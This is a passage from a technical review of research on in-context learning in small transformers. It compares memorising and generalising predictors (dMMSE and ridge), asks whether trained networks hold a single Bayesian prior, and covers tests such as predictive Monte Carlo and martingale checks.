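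The exponent of 0.7 describes memorising from scratch, so it doesn't contradict the faster-than-linear delay that Wurgaft and colleagues found in their urn tasks. Once a network can copy labels, memorising becomes much slower because little error remains to drive it.

In this model, in-context learning fades only if weight decay acts more strongly on the attention layer than on the feed-forward network. As the feed-forward network slowly memorises, copying becomes less useful, and weight decay shrinks the weights that support it.

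Singh and colleagues' networks, by contrast, lost in-context learning when trained without weight decay, and moderate weight decay seemed to prevent the loss. Applying the decay only to the attention layers did not help, but applying it to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder did. Both groups find that penalising the layers that store labels favours in-context learning, but they disagree about whether in-context learning would last without a penalty. This is perhaps because Nguyen and Reddy's prompts contain an exact copy of the query, while Singh and colleagues mostly show other images of the same character. Copying labels from the prompt may then leave more error in Singh and colleagues' networks for memorising to remove.

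### Where the comparison with dMMSE and ridge breaks down

Each regression prompt comes from a single task, which the network has to infer. In classification, Wurgaft and colleagues count each item-label pair as a task, so one prompt contains many tasks and the query directly indicates which one is relevant. They add noise to the items, which leaves the memorising predictor with some uncertainty about which stored item a noisy one came from.

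In linear regression, dMMSE has a lower training loss than ridge at every finite M. But in Nguyen and Reddy's noiseless task, a perfect memoriser and a perfect copier both make no errors, so a difference in training loss between them can't explain why a network would give up copying. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention never matches items perfectly, which gives stored labels a small advantage, but they did not test this.

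The strategy that replaces in-context learning may be only partly memorising. Singh et al. (2025) found that the network finally settled on what they call context-constrained in-weights learning, which uses stored labels together with information from the prompt. A test that removes the query's class from the prompt could therefore underestimate how much the network has memorised.

### What carries over to language models

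These experiments used small networks and artificial sequences, so they do not show which predictor a language model follows. The regression comparison cannot be applied directly to ordinary text, which has no list of tasks and no exact predictors.

Singh and colleagues also tested data closer to language, replacing the images with token embeddings from four LLaMA models and grouping these embeddings into 3,200 classes. In-context learning was again temporary whenever it appeared. But the prompts were still lists of labelled items, and the network was not a language model.

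Singh and colleagues also made some classes much more common than others, as words are in natural text. In-context learning appeared much later and faded slowly when a class's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, and it never appeared when frequency was inversely proportional to the square of the rank. They suggest that the large number of rare items in text may explain why nobody had documented this fading in language models by 2023.

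A single threshold is also less meaningful when some tasks are more common than others. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which one network stored the labels of common classes and read the labels of rare classes from the prompt. A language model could similarly memorise its most common tasks and use a general method for rare ones.

The circuits are another link to language models, where researchers have found both induction heads and vectors that represent tasks. However, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* notes that no one has yet found the circuit that produces these vectors in language models. A more direct test would be to mix a known number of artificial tasks, such as Markov chains, into a language model's training text. The exact predictors would be known for that part of the data, but the result might not apply to the rest.

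### What depends on the family

In every family, having more tasks favours generalising because it slows memorising but has much less effect on the time needed to learn the general method. For Markov chains, the induction head appears after about the same number of steps at any M above the lower boundary. The topic model makes a similar prediction about the amount of data.

Later returns to memorising vary more between tasks. Networks trained on regression or Markov chains return to memorising at intermediate M, whereas in classification this depends on the network and weight decay. Capacity seems not to affect Nguyen and Reddy's threshold, but it is the leading explanation for the upper boundary in Markov chains.

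Width can have opposite effects in different experiments. Park and colleagues found that a network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it generalised from transitions. Wider regression networks also tend to memorise more tasks. But in Singh and colleagues' experiments, wider networks kept their in-context learning for longer, perhaps because the extra width made it easier for the two strategies to coexist.

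The change with M is also more abrupt in some families. Near the lower boundary for Markov chains and the threshold in classification, networks trained from different initial weights mostly behave like those on one side or the other, with few in between. An induction head helps little until both of its attention layers work, so it tends to form suddenly. Regression networks often spend a long time between dMMSE and ridge, so a threshold found in one family is a poor guide to how sharp the change will be in another.

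## Which prior does the trained transformer hold?

Raventós and colleagues put the word "non-Bayesian" in the title of their paper, even though ridge, which their transformers approach when M is large, is itself a Bayes predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues study much the same behaviour and cautiously conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian. Part of the disagreement is about the word, which can stand for any of these claims:

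- The model's predictions match those of a Bayesian with one particular prior, such as the set of training tasks.
- The model's predictions are consistent with some single prior, whatever that prior is.
- Training chooses between predictors roughly as Bayes' rule would.

Raventós and colleagues deny only that their transformers match the prior that generated the training prompts.

Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is more useful to ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. For a learner that prefers simple predictors, the predictor that generalises can be the Bayesian choice even though it doesn't minimise the training loss. This is a fair reply, but it makes it easy to call a learner Bayesian, because with enough freedom in the assumptions, almost any behaviour is optimal under some of them. The claim about training is informative only if a few assumptions, held constant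 across many runs, predict what the networks do. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula does this well, though so far only on seen tasks.

Neither position settles whether a transformer's answers fit any single prior. One way to test this is to compare those answers with predictions from priors other than the task set and the Gaussian.

### Blurring the training tasks

A transformer might store its training tasks imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues model this with a prior that puts a Gaussian cloud of width ε around each of the M tasks. The posterior mean is then a weighted average of M ridge-like estimates, each of which shrinks towards a stored task instead of towards zero:

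ŵ = Σ_i β_i (XᵀX/σ² + I/ε²)⁻¹ (Xᵀy/σ² + w⁽ⁱ⁾/ε²).

The weight β_i is large when cloud i fits the examples well. As ε shrinks to zero, the formula becomes dMMSE. When ε is very large, the clouds merge into a prior much wider than the generating distribution. Raventós and colleagues chose the width ε that gave the lowest loss on new tasks, but the transformer still did better than this smoothed dMMSE when trained on 2¹³ or more tasks. They conclude that the transformer's algorithm is more sophisticated than smoothed dMMSE.

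The result counts against narrow clouds, but the transformer's margin over the best width can't be large. With 2¹³ tasks and ε = 1, the clouds overlap so much that their combined density at a typical new task is within about 4% of a smooth Gaussian with variance 2. The smoothed predictor is then almost exactly ridge with half the correct penalty, and its loss, averaged over a prompt, is only about 1% above ridge's. (These figures are this report's own estimates.) The best width must do at least as well as ε = 1, and the transformer can't beat ridge on new tasks.

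With enough tasks and enough blur, a blurred task set becomes a Gaussian prior and the individual tasks no longer affect it, so the two are not always distinct alternatives.

### Tasks from a Laplace distribution

If a transformer's prior follows the generating distribution, changing that distribution should change its predictions. Raventós and colleagues tested this by drawing each coordinate of w from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The Bayes predictor for Laplace tasks is nonlinear in the targets, so it differs from ridge regression. A learner that kept only the mean and covariance of its tasks would still use ridge.

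Above the threshold, the transformers' loss on new Laplace tasks approached that of a baseline. Raventós and colleagues conclude that the transformers learn the optimal estimator for Laplace tasks, as they do for Gaussian ones. This seems to be evidence against a purely Gaussian account.

However, the baseline was also a transformer, trained on unlimited Laplace tasks to approximate the exact predictor. If it had also learned ridge, the two transformers' predictions would still have matched. A comparison with ridge would have settled this, but the experiment did not include one.

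The comparison would also need to be precise. A rough calculation for this report, using a formula for high-dimensional problems, suggests that ridge with the right penalty has a loss only a few per cent higher than the exact Laplace predictor's, averaged over a prompt. The gap is largest at about six to eight examples, where it might reach a tenth of the loss. It falls to about 2% by the end of the prompt, because the examples then outweigh either prior. Two curves this close are hard to tell apart on a plot that also shows the much larger losses at small M.

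The Laplace result therefore shows that a large finite set of tasks can substitute for unlimited tasks when the tasks come from another distribution. It doesn't show that the transformer has learned the shape of that distribution beyond its covariance. A direct test would measure how far the network's predictions are from those of each of the two predictors on prompts with six to eight examples.

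### A prior that contains both

A Bayesian needn't choose between the task set and the Gaussian. It could give the set a prior weight a and the Gaussian the remaining 1 − a. The posterior mean is then

ŵ = q·ŵ_dMMSE + (1 − q)·ŵ_ridge,

where q is the posterior probability that the task came from the set. Bayes' rule gives its odds:

q/(1 − q) = a/(1 − a) × [ (1/M) Σ_i L(w⁽ⁱ⁾) ] / [ average of L(w) over the Gaussian ].

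L(w) is the likelihood of the examples under task w. The last factor compares how well the two parts of the prior predicted the examples, so q changes with every example in the prompt.

When a prompt comes from a seen task and its examples have ruled out the other stored tasks, the sum reduces to the likelihood of the true task, divided by M. That likelihood is 2ᵇ times the Gaussian average, where b is the number of bits the prompt carries about w. By the earlier estimate, b is 24 for a full prompt, so the examples favour the set over the Gaussian by a factor of about 2²⁴/M, or roughly 500 to 1 when M = 2¹⁵.

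The table shows the same calculation over the course of a prompt, with 2¹⁵ tasks and random inputs, which lower the total to about 22 bits. All the numbers are rough estimates made for this report, and individual prompts can differ from them by a few bits.

| Examples | Bits about w | Factor favouring the task set | Largest prior weight that keeps q below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | about 1 | 10% |
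| 8 | 15 to 16 | 2 to 3 | 4% |
| 12 | 19 to 20 | about 25 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 22 | about 130 | 0.1% |

With four examples, many stored tasks still fit, and their average likelihood is close to the Gaussian's. That average rises relative to the Gaussian's only when the prompt contains more than the 15 bits needed to identify one task.

If a transformer trained on 2¹⁵ tasks had a mixed prior that put a weight of, say, one half on the task set, it would behave like dMMSE by the end of a seen-task prompt. Its expected squared error on the last prediction would be close to the noise variance of 0.25, whereas ridge's is about 0.5. The actual transformers stay near ridge on seen tasks, and more data brings them nearer. So if they have a mixed prior at all, its weight on the task set is at most about a thousandth. The two-layer network of Carroll and colleagues follows ridge with only 362 tasks and less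 noisy data. There, a seen-task prompt raises the odds on the task set by a factor in the hundreds of thousands, so the weight would have to be below one in a million.

When trained on only 2⁵ tasks, the network of Raventós and colleagues matched dMMSE even on a new task halfway between two stored ones. Both stored tasks are about 2.2 away from the new task and fit a full prompt from it very poorly. The examples in such a prompt typically favour the Gaussian by more than 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, so a Bayesian predictor that gave the Gaussian even a one-in-a-trillion prior probability would have switched to ridge.

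A mixed prior with moderate weights would give nearly the best possible predictions on both kinds of prompt, because it would use dMMSE when a stored task fits and ridge when none does. The transformers at either extreme instead apply one predictor to every prompt, including prompts that the other clearly suits better.

### Weights that training fixes

The weighted average that Wurgaft and colleagues fit to their networks looks like the mixed-prior formula, but its weight p depends only on the number of training steps and the number of tasks. The weight is therefore the same at every example in a prompt, whether or not the prompt matches a stored task.

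Wurgaft and colleagues call their model hierarchical Bayesian because p is the posterior probability of the memorising predictor given the training data. But a consistent Bayesian would also treat the prompt as evidence about which predictor to trust. When the training data leave the odds near even, the prompt should usually determine which predictor gets most of the weight. With 256 tasks, a full prompt from a seen task favours the memorising predictor by about 2²²/2⁸, or 16,000 to 1. Their formula omits this update, so it describes training as Bayesian, but not the way the network combines the two predictors within a prompt.

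The evidence favours the fixed weight. Raventós and colleagues' network, trained on 2¹⁰ tasks, did better than dMMSE but worse than ridge on tasks halfway between training tasks. A mixed prior would have produced ridge's predictions there after a few examples. Some doubt remains because the results are averaged over positions. A better test would estimate the weight separately at each position, for prompts from both seen and new tasks.

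If the weight really is fixed, the network's predictions don't correspond to any single prior. Coin flips show why. Let the memorising predictor assume that a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal probability, and let the generalising predictor treat every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Now average their predictions with a fixed weight of one half:

- The probability of heads, heads, tails is 0.5 × 0.743 × 0.180 = 6.7%.
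- The probability of heads, tails, heads is 0.5 × 0.257 × 0.5 = 6.4%.

A Bayesian with a single prior over coins must give these two sequences the same probability, because the order of the flips carries no information about the coin. If the weights followed Bayes' rule, both probabilities would be 6.4%.

A sequence is exchangeable if its probability doesn't depend on its order. By de Finetti's representation theorem, any model under which an infinite sequence is exchangeable makes the same predictions as a Bayesian with some prior over an unknown distribution. The converse also holds, so for data of this kind, a model's predictions are consistent with a single prior exactly when the sequence is exchangeable under the model.

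Shuffling the examples in a prompt isn't enough to detect the problem. In the coin example, both predictors use only the numbers of heads and tails so far, so the order of the flips doesn't affect the blend's next prediction. The inconsistency appears only when the blend's successive predictions are considered together.

### Letting the model continue the prompt

*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses a method called predictive Monte Carlo, which doesn't need a list of candidate priors. It can therefore reveal a prior that a comparison with candidates would miss because nobody had included it. The network continues a prompt with its own samples, and the researchers estimate the task from the completed sequence. They repeat this many times, and the distribution of the estimates approximates the network's posterior. Starting from an empty prompt gives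 its prior.

The method works because a Bayesian predictor that generates data from its own predictions behaves as though it had first drawn a task from its posterior and then generated all the data from that task, so a long enough continuation is sufficient to identify the task.

Aswadi and colleagues first show this with a transformer trained on flips of coins whose biases were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Given 5 ones and 27 zeros, the transformer generated 450 more flips, and they treated the share of ones in the whole sequence as one draw of the bias. A thousand such draws closely followed the exact posterior, and draws from an empty prompt followed the uniform prior.

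For regression, each step draws a new input from the standard Gaussian and samples a target from the network's prediction. After 56 steps, ordinary least squares estimates w from all the input-target pairs. Networks trained on squared error output only a mean, not a distribution to sample from, so Aswadi and colleagues trained new two-layer networks that divide the possible targets into 256 intervals and give each a probability. Their results come from these networks, with one random seed, rather than from the networks in earlier studies.

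### Can equal predictions hide different posteriors?

Aswadi and colleagues argue that comparing predictions is fragile, and give a two-dimensional example. The prompt contains one pair, x = (1, 1) and y = 1, from which one can infer only that the two coordinates of w add up to about 1. The posterior mean is (0.5, 0.5) under both a Gaussian prior and a spike-and-slab prior, but the posteriors have different shapes. The Gaussian prior gives a single cluster centred on the mean. The spike-and-slab prior makes each coordinate probably close to zero and occasionally large, so its posterior has one cluster where the first coordinate accounts for nearly all of the target and another where the second does.

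For the query x = (1, −1), both posteriors have a predictive mean of 0. With the Gaussian prior, 0 is also the most likely value, but with the spike-and-slab prior, the target will probably be some distance above or below 0. The distances from dMMSE and ridge compare only mean predictions, so they don't capture this difference.

But the example covers only one prompt, and on a less symmetrical prompt the two means would generally differ. Tweedie's formula implies that if the noise is Gaussian and its size is known, the posterior means for all possible targets determine the prior. Two different priors therefore can't give the same mean predictions on every prompt. If a network is Bayesian and matches ridge exactly on every prompt, its prior must be the Gaussian.

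In practice the match is only approximate, and published comparisons average over prompts, so a moderate difference between priors could go unnoticed. The Laplace experiment is an example.

### What the recovered posteriors look like

With 8 training tasks, the draws from an empty prompt cluster around those tasks and don't resemble the Gaussian. For a prompt with eight examples from one of these tasks, the recovered posterior closely matches the one dMMSE uses. This is good evidence that the network has stored the tasks, because the researchers gave the method no information about them.

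Both of the main phenomena also appear in the posterior. As M grows, the recovered posterior moves from the memorising posterior towards the generalising one, on prompts from both seen and new tasks. With 32 tasks, it first approaches the generalising posterior during training, then moves to the memorising one. Aswadi and colleagues call the change with M the task diversity threshold, but they compare only fully trained networks and don't test which way extra data moves the networks.

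The recovered prior is less informative at large M, where its distances from the task set and from the Gaussian become hard to tell apart. In the urn tasks with prompts of 16 balls, however, the change from memorising to generalising is visible in the posterior but not in the comparison of predictions.

New-task prompts in regression are the exception. With 8 training tasks, the posterior recovered from these prompts matches neither the memorising nor the generalising one. Aswadi and colleagues offer two explanations but don't know which is right. The network may depart from both posteriors on unfamiliar prompts, or its predictions may not be consistent enough for the method to work.

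The length of the continuations may also contribute, because least squares uses the 8 prompt pairs as well as the 56 generated ones. If the network behaved exactly like dMMSE and generated all 56 targets from one stored task, the least-squares estimate would still land about an eighth of the way from that task to the new one. By this report's rough calculation, this shifts each coordinate by about 0.12, more than the random error of about 0.07 in the fit. So even a perfect memoriser would seem to match neither posterior exactly. In the urn tasks, where the prompt is only 16 of 255 observations, the recovered posterior on a new-task prompt agrees with the memorising one.

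A simple control would be to run dMMSE through the same procedure. If its recovered posterior were off by as much as the network's, the mismatch would come from the short continuations. Fitting w only to the generated pairs would also remove the bias.

### Does any single prior fit?

Predictive Monte Carlo always produces a distribution of estimates, even for a model without a coherent posterior. This distribution is a posterior only if the model's predictions satisfy a condition such as exchangeability. For Markov chains, the corresponding condition is that the probability of a sequence depends only on its first state and its transition counts.

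Aswadi and colleagues don't verify these conditions for their networks. They argue that agreement between the output and a known posterior is enough confirmation. That is reasonable for seen-task prompts, but it doesn't help with the new-task prompts, where there is no such agreement.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) test the martingale property, which follows from exchangeability. Suppose a model predicts the next observation, then generates some observations of its own and predicts again. Averaged over many continuations, the later prediction must equal the original one, since the model has received no new information. A model that fails this test can't be exchangeable, so no single prior explains its predictions, but a model can pass without being exchangeable.

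The blended coin predictor fails this test. After one head, it gives the next flip a 74.3% chance of heads, but if it generates that flip itself, its average prediction for the following one is 73.8%. The test detects a fixed weight that shuffling the prompt would not reveal.

Falck and colleagues applied two such checks to language models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One check compares the average of early generated values with the average of late ones, and the other tests whether a generated value correlates with later changes. The prompts contained coin flips, Gaussian numbers or invented patient records. Given 50 observed flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, but violations became more frequent when they generated 100. In the main Gaussian test, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

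Falck and colleagues also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrinks with more data at the rate a Bayesian's would. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it shrank too slowly. They conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

That conclusion applies to a Bayesian who regards the data as exchangeable. A language model is trained on text, where order usually matters, so it might reasonably predict that a list of numbers will drift or follow a pattern. Small errors also accumulate when a model's own output is fed back to it. If the model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, 63% of 100-step continuations will go wrong at least once. Falck and colleagues allow for these errors by keeping the continuations short and removing outliers.

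None of these results carries over to transformers trained only on regression, whose training sequences were all exchangeable. For those transformers, the martingale test would address whether a network between dMMSE and ridge has some intermediate prior or no single prior at all, which its distances from the two predictors leave open. The test would be most informative at intermediate values of M, since dMMSE and ridge would both pass it and a fixed blend of them should fail.

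The main obstacle is the number of samples needed. In the coin example, the drift is half a percentage point, and detecting it reliably would take several thousand continuations from a single prompt. Aswadi and colleagues report the same difficulty with TabPFN, a transformer trained to make predictions from small tables. Checks of a weaker condition on TabPFN have needed so many samples that they remain inconclusive.
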